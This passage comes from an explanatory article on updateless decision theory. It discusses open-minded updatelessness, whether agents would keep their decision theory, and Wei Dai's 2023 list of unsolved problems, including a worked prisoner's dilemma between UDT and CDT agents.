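Another proposal, open-minded updatelessness, lets an agent revise its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had overlooked, but not when it observes which possibility is actual. One defender argues that if the agent knows a specific reason the policy would do harm, such as other agents punishing it, the theory itself can recommend abandoning the policy. If the agent knows of no such reason, expecting harm would be arbitrary. Soto thinks this helps identify sensible commitments but doesn't remove the trade-off,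 because the agent must still decide whether to commit now or keep thinking.

All these proposals also give up some of the stability that made UDT attractive. Dai, in the discussion under Soto's post, asks whether an agent that could change its decision theory would keep the one it has. An agent that plans by first working out what it will later choose never abandons a plan, because it never plans to do anything it would later refuse to do. But before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, it would still change itself into an agent that pays. Demski and colleagues regard this as a kind of inconsistency. An agent that updates on calculations would likewise change itself before calculating the digit of pi. People who think a correct theory needn't recommend itself won't mind this, but they also have less reason to stop updating.

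### Dai's doubts

Dai later became unsure whether UDT was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he suggests that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute may have made a mistake by presenting FDT as a clear advance. He thinks academic philosophers might have taken more interest if the institute had said that this line of thought reveals problems few people had noticed. These problems include the difficulty of being updateless about mathematics, and races to commit, where the order in which agents reason can matter as well as the order in which they act.

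Some of the other problems arise even if the agent has a good prior. One is that UDT has no place for selfish values, the difficulty he raised about Bomb. Another is whether different answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem are just different preferences about one's copies and, if so, where those preferences come from. He also points out that UDT assumes an agent can read its own program and work out mathematically which other agents will choose as it does. People can't do this, and he doesn't know how they should reason about such correlations instead.

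In another of Dai's problems, a population consists mostly of UDT agents, with a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify. They meet in random pairs to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If 90% of the population follows UDT, those agents do best to cooperate, which gets them 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, compared with 1 if they all defected. But the CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The UDT agents can see that the agents who ignore the correlation do better, but they have no better policy available. Dai asks what this implies but doesn't answer. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory by then, and as far as he knew, nobody had found a definitive solution to any of the problems on his list.
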